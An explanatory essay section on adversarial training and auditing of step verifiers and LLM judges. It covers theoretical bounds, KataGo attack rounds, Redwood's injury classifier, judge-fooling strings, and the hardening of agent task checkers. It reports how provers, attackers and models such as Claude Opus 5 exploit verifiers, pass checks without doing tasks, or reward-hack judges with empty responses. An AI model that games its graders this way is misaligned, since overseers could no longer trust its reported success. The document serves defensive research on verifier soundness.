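### Learning from the steps that its own verdicts provoke

These limits hold for any sequence of steps. If the steps come from a fixed source, learning is easier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by four of the same five researchers, shows that a team then needs only

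(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled arguments. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits all the labels will err on at most a share ε of new arguments from that source. For 1,024 candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,150 arguments.

The guarantee no longer holds once the prover revises its argument in response to the verdicts. If the verifier rejects a step, the prover may keep replacing it until one passes. The revised argument then no longer comes from the source that supplied the training data.

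The paper therefore sets a stronger goal: a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty argument, whoever wrote it. If a trusted solver can list every correct argument for each training problem, the formula above still applies, with problems in place of arguments. Any departure from the list then serves as an example of an error, but nobody could write such a list for a question of law or policy.

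If the team has only one randomly chosen correct argument per problem, the number of arguments it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers rather than to the logarithm of that number. The method in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* accepts an argument only if every candidate that fits the data accepts it, so it never accepts a faulty one. With 1,024 candidates, the bound shows that about 71,000 arguments are enough to ensure, again with 99% confidence, that the method rejects at most 1% of valid arguments.

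The later paper also examines where the training steps should come from. Balcan and colleagues prove that training a verifier on transcripts of a prover working with an expert can fail, even if the expert's verdicts are always right. In their example, the prover changes its behaviour after a wrong rejection and proposes one invalid step about half the time. The expert never wrongly rejects anything, so that step almost never appears in the transcripts. The trained verifier sometimes rejects valid steps, and the prover may then propose the invalid step, which the verifier's training gave it no reason to reject.

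The same could happen with the drug-trial argument. A verifier that has learned to distrust "some" rejects the valid step in which *some* trial drugs lower blood pressure and *all* drugs that do so cause fainting. The prover rewrites the step so that *every* trial drug lowers blood pressure and *most* drugs that do so cause fainting. The verifier accepts this version, which is invalid. An expert would have accepted the first version, so the transcripts would not contain the second.

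In the constructed example, a verifier trained on m transcripts has a soundness error rate at least of order d/m, unless it rejects a substantial share of valid steps. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of verifiers is. The rate falls to roughly 1/m if the verifier trains on the steps that follow its own verdicts.

This is a good argument for attacking the current verifier instead of collecting a fixed dataset. But Balcan and colleagues built the example to be difficult, and the constant in front of d/m is at most about 0.006. The theorem shows how the gap grows with d, but the gap may not be large for any particular dataset.

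They also turn their mistake bounds into a guarantee for the prover and verifier together. A prover that writes a valid next step half the time completes a valid ten-step argument once in 1,024 attempts. With a reliable verifier and up to 14 tries per step, it almost always succeeds. The verifier's soundness errors determine how often the system returns a wrong argument, while its completeness errors mainly make it stop without an answer. The guarantee covers new problems from the same source, even when the prover's output depends on the verifier's verdicts, but it assumes the prover used in training and no longer applies if developers later retrain that prover against the verifier.

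### When each round of training leaves errors

Elimination works because a discarded candidate never comes back, but a retrained neural network may again misjudge a kind of step it has already seen. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study a loop in which training never fully succeeds. They had datasets such as Adversarial NLI in mind, but their theorems cover any classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

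In each round, training produces a classifier that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the current training distribution. Attackers then find every case it gets wrong, which is far more than real attackers could find. The next training distribution mixes, in equal parts, the original cases and the errors from each round so far. The final prediction is a vote among the classifiers from all the rounds.

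If ε is zero, no classifier repeats an earlier one's mistake, so no two are wrong about the same case and a majority vote of three is always right.

If ε is above zero, the classifiers can share some mistakes. The second classifier trains on a distribution that is half original cases and half errors of the first. Its error on the mixture is at most ε, so it gets at most a share 2ε of the first classifier's errors wrong. Those errors made up at most ε of all cases, so both classifiers are wrong on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs. A vote of three fails only where at least two are wrong, so its error is at most

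2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

This assumes that the original cases are representative. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 2.75%, compared with 5% for a single classifier. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.11%, compared with 1%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the loop can run for any number of rounds under all these rules and still leave the vote with an error of at least ε²/8, or about 0.0003 for ε = 0.05.

With that value of ε, their construction has 3,200 equally common cases. Each classifier gets 40 of them wrong, 39 of its own and one that every classifier gets wrong. The attackers find all 40 and add them to the training data. But the shared case makes up only 2.5% of each batch of errors, below the 5% that training tolerates, so the next classifier can miss it again. After 40 rounds, the first batch is such a small part of the mixture that a classifier can repeat the first classifier's errors. The vote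 corrects every error except the shared one, which is 1/3,200 of the cases.

For a step verifier, this would mean that attackers found and labelled the same fallacy in every round without ever getting rid of it. The individual verifiers wouldn't improve either, since each would still get 40 cases wrong. Developers usually deploy the latest verifier, not a vote, and the proof guarantees little about that verifier. After two rounds of retraining, the original cases make up a third of the mixture, so the verifier's error on them could be as high as 3ε, or 15%.

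A large network can often memorise all the fooling steps in its training set, but this doesn't make ε zero, because ε in the theory is the error on the whole distribution, including steps of the same kind that nobody collected.

The lower limit shows only that a loop *can* stall. To see how often one does, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on the SNLI entailment dataset and an image dataset. For SNLI, they trained a small network on 50,000 examples and kept only those it classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They then ran the loop 50 times, giving more weight to the examples each classifier got wrong instead of using human attackers. On both datasets, the error of the vote levelled off above zero.

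The worst runs tended to resemble the constructed example, with early classifiers sharing mistakes that the vote also made. A measure of this resemblance from round 4 or 6 correlated with the vote's error after 20 or more rounds, at 0.46 on one dataset and 0.68 on the other. The vote's own error in that early round was a poor predictor of its later error. Some of the correlation may arise simply because the measure uses the vote's errors. The SNLI network also had only about 120,000 parameters, so a large model might behave differently. Still, a team can easily check whether successive verifiers keep missing the same steps, and this may be more informative than the fooling rate.

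Accuracy in the 20-round experiment with crowdworkers levelled off too, though that could have had many other causes.

### Disputed labels and nested loops

The loop also tends to collect disputed cases, which have no settled label. Suppose 10% of cases are disputed, with labels that are effectively coin flips, and ε is 5%. The first classifier gets half of the disputed cases wrong whatever it has learned, which is 5% of all cases. It can get at most another 5% wrong elsewhere. At least half of the errors that attackers find are therefore disputed cases. When these errors make up half of the next training mixture, the share of disputed cases rises from 10% to at least 30%.

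Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of disputed cases, δ, is larger than ε, disputed cases make up a substantial part of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. People rarely split evenly on real cases, and a classifier can learn which answer they favour. But a disputed share of 10% is plausible for entailment, given that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a second cluster of opinion on 20% of their sentence pairs. A more careful labeller would not remove this problem, which is in addition to careless mistakes.

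Shirali and colleagues propose a nested loop that can reduce the error further. Three ordinary rounds produce a vote, and attackers look for its errors. Those errors go into the data for a second set of three rounds, and the errors of both votes go into the data for a third set. A final vote combines the three results. The final error is at most 543ε³, again assuming representative cases.

Because of the large constant, the limit is lower than 11ε² only when ε is below about 2%. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.05% instead of 0.11%. With ε = 0.05, it is 6.8%, which is worse than a single classifier's 5%, though the actual error may be well below the limit. The design also takes nine rounds in sequence, because teams working in parallel might find the same errors. It can also stall, at an error of ε³/2.

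Boosting, an older technique, has no such floor, and its error falls exponentially with the number of rounds. It raises the weight of a case every time a classifier gets it wrong, so the shared case among the 3,200 would soon dominate the training data. Shirali and colleagues consider boosting impractical here because computing the weights exactly requires a sum over every possible case. Developers could still use the idea by giving more weight to steps that have fooled several verifiers in a row. But valid steps mislabeled as invalid would gain weight too, because a good verifier would disagree with those labels in every round.

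### Average error is not soundness

The error rates in this theory are averages over a fixed distribution of cases, but soundness depends on the worst step a prover can find. Suppose the shared case among the 3,200 is an invalid step. The vote is correct on 99.97% of cases, and a prover that picks cases at random gets the invalid step past it once in 3,200 attempts. A prover rewarded for passing could come to use that step in most of its arguments, and the vote's accuracy on the original cases would not change.

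Shirali and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem, in which the remaining errors happen to include the cases that matter most in practice, so they want the average error to be very low.

A lower average does delay the prover's discovery of the remaining error. Reinforcement learning can easily generate 3,200 samples in a short run, but a prover might never produce a step that it writes once in ten billion attempts. This protection is hard to rely on, because the verifier's scores guide the prover's search. If the verifier scores partly flawed steps higher than obviously bad ones, those scores can lead the prover toward the error.

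### Mistake limits for neural networks

A limit on the number of mistakes avoids this weakness because it holds even when the prover seeks out errors. But there may be no finite limit when the verifier has continuously adjustable parameters, as neural networks do in theory.

This can happen with a single parameter. In one version of the drug-trial argument, every trial drug lowers blood pressure, x% of drugs that lower blood pressure cause fainting, and the conclusion is that some trial drug causes fainting. A loose labelling standard might count this step as valid when x is above some cutoff, which the verifier has to learn. If the verifier has learned that 60% is too low and 90% is high enough, an attacker can try 75%. The cutoff could be on either side of 75%, so either verdict could be wrong. After the verifier is retrained on the correct label, the attacker picks a value inside the remaining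 gap.

When a verifier is learning a cutoff in whole percentages, an attacker can force at most six mistakes, but with unlimited decimals the mistakes may never end. The same cutoff would be easy to learn from a fixed source of steps, because few steps would fall inside the narrow gap where the cutoff could still lie, whereas an attacker can put every step there.

Parameters have limited precision on a computer, so the number of possible networks is finite. But a model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion versions, and the limit for a majority vote would be 128 billion mistakes. Nobody could carry out such a vote, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms may be too slow to run even in smaller cases. A real network might make fewer mistakes, but counting candidates gives developers no useful limit.

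Even a small limit on the number of mistakes doesn't let a team know when the last one has happened. With one fallacy among 1,024 patterns, a majority-vote verifier accepts everything until the fallacy appears. It could give a million correct verdicts in a row and still make its one mistake on the next step. A team that keeps a list of candidates can at least check whether the remaining ones still disagree, but developers who retrain a single network have no such list.

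### What APRM's convergence theorem covers

APRM, the system in which an error-writing model and a step verifier train against each other, comes with a theorem about a different kind of ending. It describes when the two models settle into an equilibrium, and it concerns a modified game. Juneja and colleagues add two terms to each model's expected reward U:

U′ = U − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + c × H(π).

Here π is the model's current policy, meaning the probabilities of its possible outputs, and π₀ is its policy before training. KL measures how much the two differ, so the first term penalises moving away from π₀. The second term rewards varied output, as measured by the entropy H. The constants τ and c set the strength of each term. According to the theorem, suitable optimisers then approach a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion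 with each update.

This may not carry over to real training. Juneja and colleagues note that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any setting of a network's weights, and that even if such a setting exists, ordinary training might not find it.

Juneja and colleagues' argument also relies on an inference that doesn't hold in general unless the players' rewards sum to zero, and APRM's rewards don't. They argue that the added terms make each player's utility strongly concave in its own policy, which roughly means that it curves downward everywhere. From this they infer that the game as a whole is "strongly monotone", the property that guarantees convergence.

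Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, and their payoffs are 3xy − x²/2 and 3xy − y²/2. Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own number, and there is an equilibrium at x = y = 0. But if both players start at 1, each gains by choosing a larger number, and they move away from it forever. To rule this out, the penalty and bonus have to outweigh each player's influence on the other's payoff. Making them that strong could keep the verifier from learning much, because the penalty holds it close to its starting point and the bonus makes its verdicts more random.

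Even if the two models converged, the verifier might not be sound. Its reward for catching an error depends on how often the error-writing model produces it. If a fallacy makes up one in a million of the steps the verifier judges, always accepting it loses the verifier only two millionths of its average reward. Training can therefore come extremely close to equilibrium while the fallacy still passes every time. This may be why APRM's verifier kept accepting theorems used outside their conditions. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem ties equilibrium to soundness, but only by assuming a prover that can produce every possible solution and so exploit every error.

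## Testing whether a retrained verifier is sound

The fooling rate can fall because the verifier improved or because the attacker got weaker. It could drop from 30% in the first round to 3% in the tenth just because the attempts became less varied. This would happen if nine in ten attempts in the tenth round reworded a fallacy that the verifier learned to reject in the second, and the rest still fooled it 30% of the time. Human attackers can also tire, and a team can run out of budget shortly before an attack would have worked.

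A quick check is to run the latest attacker against the original verifier. In SPC, the second-round attacker succeeded much more often against the original verifier than against the retrained one, so weakness wasn't the only reason for its low success rate against the retrained one. But this check can't show how the retrained verifier would do against untried attackers.

### Five measurements

Five measurements on the finished verifier help to separate these explanations.

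| Measurement | What the team does | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks of the trained kind | Tests fooling steps that it held back from retraining | The verifier memorised individual steps |
| Fresh attacker | Trains a new attacker against the finished verifier, with the same budget as the attackers in the loop | The verifier learned its old opponents' habits |
| Different kind of attack | Tests fallacies or attack methods that the loop never used | The repair covers only the trained kind |
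| Replay | Tests fooling steps from early rounds again | Later rounds undid earlier repairs |
| Valid steps | Counts how many valid steps the verifier rejects | The verifier became stricter without judging any better |

The measurements are more informative together. If a retrained verifier does well on all the invalid steps but rejects many more valid ones than before, raising the score a step needs to pass might have had the same effect as retraining. To check, developers can set each version's threshold so that both reject the same share of valid steps, then compare how many invalid steps each accepts. A verifier can also do well on the first measurement but badly on the third, like the entailment classifiers that improved over 20 rounds but did not improve on HANS.

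The fresh attacker takes the most resources of any measurement, but it is usually the most informative because it can find errors that the developers didn't think of. With enough resources it will often succeed, so it is worth recording how much it needed, as Kirchner and colleagues did for each round. The team should also run the same kind of attacker against the original verifier, because an attacker that fails there too is weak. Several attackers are better than one, since any single training run can get stuck.

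### Testing the drug-trial step

Suppose the loop has taught a verifier to reject the original drug-trial step. The table gives one test item for each measurement and shows the verdicts of two possible verifiers. One rejects any premise containing "some", and the other has learned the rule about the shared class.

| Measurement | Test item | Valid? | Learned the word | Learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
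| Unseen attack | Every bridge on the list has steel cables; some bridges with steel cables are closed; so some bridge on the list is closed | No | rejects | rejects |
| Fresh attacker | Every trial drug lowers blood pressure; nine in ten drugs that do so cause fainting; so some trial drug causes fainting | No | accepts | rejects |
| Different kind | People who chose to take the drug fainted more often than people who didn't; so the drug causes fainting | No | accepts | may accept |
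| Replay | The original step | No | rejects | rejects |
| Valid step | Some trial drugs lower blood pressure; no drug that does so is safe in pregnancy; so some trial drug is not safe in pregnancy | Yes | rejects | accepts |

A verifier that learned the word "some" and one that learned the rule could both get every item right on a test made of held-back attacks and ordinary valid steps, because "some" would appear mostly in the invalid steps. The team can prevent this by using the word equally often in valid and invalid steps. The verifier that learned the word would then get half the items right, while the other would still get them all right.

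An easy way to build such a test is to make two edited versions of a valid step, one that is still valid and one that isn't. For example, changing "drugs" to "medicines" throughout keeps the step valid, while changing "all" to "most" makes it invalid. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, tests its own verifier similarly, by changing correct actions in ways known to keep them correct or make them incorrect. If the team counts a pair only when both verdicts are right, a verifier that rejects everything scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

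Even a perfect score on these pairs wouldn't rule out errors unrelated to quantifiers, such as the third item in the table.

### What a clean audit proves

In an audit, the team draws invalid steps at random and counts how many the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a share p of all such steps, the chance that it rejects every one of n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a verifier accepts 1% of invalid steps, the probability that it accepts none of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A team that finds no accepted errors among 300 invalid steps can therefore say with 95% confidence that the acceptance rate is below about 1%. When the verifier accepts none of n invalid steps, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 steps. A single accepted error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

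The team also has to find the invalid steps. If 5% of a prover's steps are invalid, the team has to label about 6,000 steps to collect 300. Rewording a few invalid steps many times is not a good substitute, because the draws are no longer independent. Thirty versions each of ten steps may provide little more information than the ten steps alone, and a clean result on ten independent steps shows only that the rate is below 26%.

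The team also can't show that the verifier is sound by retraining and auditing it until an audit comes out clean. If the verifier still accepts 1% of invalid steps after every retraining, it has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 audits that each use 300 fresh invalid steps.

The limit from an audit applies only to steps drawn from the same source in the same way. An audit of medical steps gives no limit for legal steps, and an audit of the current prover gives none for a prover later trained against the verifier. A new attacker doesn't choose steps at random, so it can fool the verifier every time even if the verifier has passed a large audit.

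### Nine rounds of retraining a Go program

Two older projects outside reasoning made most of these measurements. The first, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier attack program had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. The attack program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

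In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. During retraining, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

The loop worked by the usual measure, since the final program, using a modest amount of search, lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers from earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new attacker from an early version of the original one, without access to the intermediate programs. The results depended on the number of visits, meaning how many positions KataGo examined before each move.

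| Opponent of the final program | KataGo's search per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained against it in the last round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| Fresh attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% |

The fresh attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the final program. It passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the original KataGo, so the nine rounds hadn't increased the computing power an attack needed at that level of search, though they had helped a good deal at higher levels.

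The new attack also used rings, but they differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These changes made little difference to humans but were enough to fool the program, much as "most" might fool a verifier that had learned to reject "some". KataGo's developer had separately trained a version on hand-made examples of the ring attack, and another new attacker won 91% of games against it at 512 visits by exploiting a different kind of weakness that involved no ring.

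A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the verifier has improved. In three of the nine rounds (5, 6 and 8), the attackers did relatively badly against the verifiers they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those verifiers too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

Go is easier than step verification in two ways. The rules determine who won, so labelling mistakes can't spoil the retraining, and a program can look ahead to see where a move leads. Go is harder in another way, because a program has to make a move, while a step verifier can reject anything doubtful and wait for another step.

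### A classifier for injuries in stories

The second project, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, used ordinary English and human labels. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and to reject the fourth if a character was injured in it. Accepting such a sentence is equivalent to a soundness error.

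The team trained the classifier against three kinds of attack in turn. Contractors first wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased these. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each stage, the team trained a new version on all the data collected so far, keeping the total amount of training data the same.

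Each working day, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned version of the classifier without being told which one it was, so fatigue and practice would have affected every version about equally. Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

Replaying attacks across versions of the verifier gave similar results. Later versions missed fewer of the attacks written against earlier ones. Attacks on the final version also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining errors were old ones that training had not fixed rather than new ones it had caused.

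The random audit didn't reveal a clear difference between the versions. Among 100,033 new story endings, labellers found 2,447 injurious ones. The original classifier missed two of them, the next version three, and the last two versions two each. These counts put every version's error rate below about 0.3%, yet contractors could fool even the best version in under half an hour.

All versions also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, because Ziegler and colleagues chose strict thresholds. These rejections do little harm when a story generator can write another sentence. But a step verifier that rejected a quarter of valid steps at random would pass only 6% of valid ten-step arguments on the first attempt.

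Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler gave a much harsher assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022), writing that the classifier was not robust. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The contractors' attacks had mostly been borderline, such as an indirect hint that somebody had been hurt the day before. Many contractors also reused the same simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks.

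dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to stop leaving such signs. But the small classifier may also have been unable to learn from the attacks, since at an ordinary threshold of 0.5 it still accepted over 99% of a held-back set of tool-assisted ones. For this reason, the post doesn't treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

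### Language-model judges after a repair

More recent tests concern language models that judge whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. These models assess whole answers, mostly in mathematics, and have a reference that a step verifier would usually lack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many of them accept short responses with no content. GPT-4o accepted ten such responses 14.6% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one response on one test was 53.6%.

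Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solution openings with no substantive content, labelled as wrong, to an existing judge's 160,000 training examples. They checked that none of the ten test responses was among the additions. The resulting judge accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average, and its agreement with human verdicts was almost unchanged (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). It therefore did well on valid answers and on unseen attacks of the kind it was trained to reject.

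In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) then searched other language models for new strings that fool judges. They tested both the repaired judge and the existing one, which had the same base model but was trained without the 20,000 extra examples. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string in a set fooled the judge.

| Questions | Known strings, without repair | Known strings, with repair | New strings, without repair | New strings, with repair |
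|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Many subjects | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

The repair removed nearly all the known exploits but hardly any of the new ones. The set of new strings was much larger, which partly explains its higher rates, but not why the repair barely changed them.

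Li, Wu and Liu also retrained judges. Before retraining, one of them, Omni-Judge, accepted attacks on 99% of questions when the attacks came from the kind of model used to find its training strings. After retraining, that fell to 0%. Its error rate on strings found with other families of models went from 30% to 32%. The researchers sorted the strings into nine classes, varied how many of each they used, and found that variety helped.

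| Strings used to retrain Omni-Judge | Error rate on other families' strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | at least 98.5% |
| 265, in the proportions found | 32% | 100% |
| The same 265, balanced across the classes | 10% | 100% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 98% | 100% |
| 10 that covered all nine classes | 4% | 100% |
| 5 from five different classes | 1% | 83.5% |

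Retraining on the ten most effective attacks made the judge far worse on other attacks. The last row looks best apart from the final column, where the judge had started to reject one correct answer in six. The results for the small balanced sets come from one training run each, and for another judge the mix of strings hardly mattered. Still, the obvious policy of keeping the most successful fooling steps for retraining may be a bad one.

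After retraining, Li, Wu and Liu searched again for new strings that would fool each judge. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge, but a similar search before retraining had found only 35 genuine exploits, each of which worked on a single question, so the search was already a weak attack on this judge. The result of 0 out of 807 for Qwen3-30B is better evidence, because that judge had been easy to fool before retraining.

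They also used Qwen3-30B as the judge that rewarded a small prover on mathematics problems. With the original judge, the prover's training collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. With the retrained judge, the prover didn't collapse into exploiting false acceptances in any of the 20 runs. The retrained judge also stopped accepting nearly all empty responses, an exploit that had emerged during the prover's training, so the repair extended beyond the strings used to retrain the judge.

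More computation per decision makes KataGo more resistant to attacks, but it doesn't reliably do the same for a judge. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. Its false acceptance rate fell from 51% to 5% on questions from many subjects, but rose from 88% to 96% on grade-school mathematics.

*TrustJev* (2026) describes a more successful defence for a model that applies a policy to untrusted evidence. The model was right 99.4% of the time under existing attacks and 99.7% under new ones, while several other trained defences did worse on the new attacks. But these attacks came from fixed sets, and an attacker that adapted to the model might succeed more often.

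### Repairs against a stronger attacker

The most complete recent test uses ordinary programs as verifiers, so each repair patches code instead of retraining a model. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model spend up to 15 rounds attacking and repairing the programs that check 102 computer tasks. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then tried to pass the checks without doing the tasks.

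Claude Opus 5's success rate with a list of published exploits fell from 95% to 18% when the verifiers were moved to an isolated environment before the first round, and later fell to 5%. Its success rate fell much less when it could read the verifier's code.

| Stage | Attacks that succeed with the code visible | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 93% |
| After isolation | 96% | 94% |
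| After 2 rounds | 77% | 93% |
| After 5 rounds | 73% | 92% |
| After 10 rounds | 67% | 92% |
| After 15 rounds | 63% | 91% |

This is good evidence that repeated rounds can help against an attacker stronger than the one in the loop. A single repair using one batch of attacks, with similar checks on honest solutions, left the attack success rate at 83%. But the gains from repeated rounds slowed, and most attacks still worked at the end. Without the checks on honest solutions, attacks succeeded only 58% of the time, but the share of honest attempts that passed dropped to 71%.

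### Which remaining errors a prover will find

A prover that trains against a verifier won't necessarily exploit the error the verifier is most likely to accept. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of steps with fallacy A and 10% with fallacy B, but the prover writes A once in 10,000 steps and B once in 100. The prover will earn reward for B about 17 times as often as for A.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on mathematics with a prover of 1.5 billion parameters. They taught the prover to produce 14 known exploits at different rates, then multiplied each exploit's rate by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The prover came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the exploit that had the highest product. That exploit also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. The method works only for exploits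 already on the list, and it predicts only which one comes first. In several runs, the prover later switched to another exploit that the judge accepted more often.

In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that the prover had used first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the prover switched to a different exploit. The number of errors a repair removes is therefore a poor guide to its value. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares two repairs that remove the same number of a verifier's errors, and finds that the models trained afterwards can differ in true accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.
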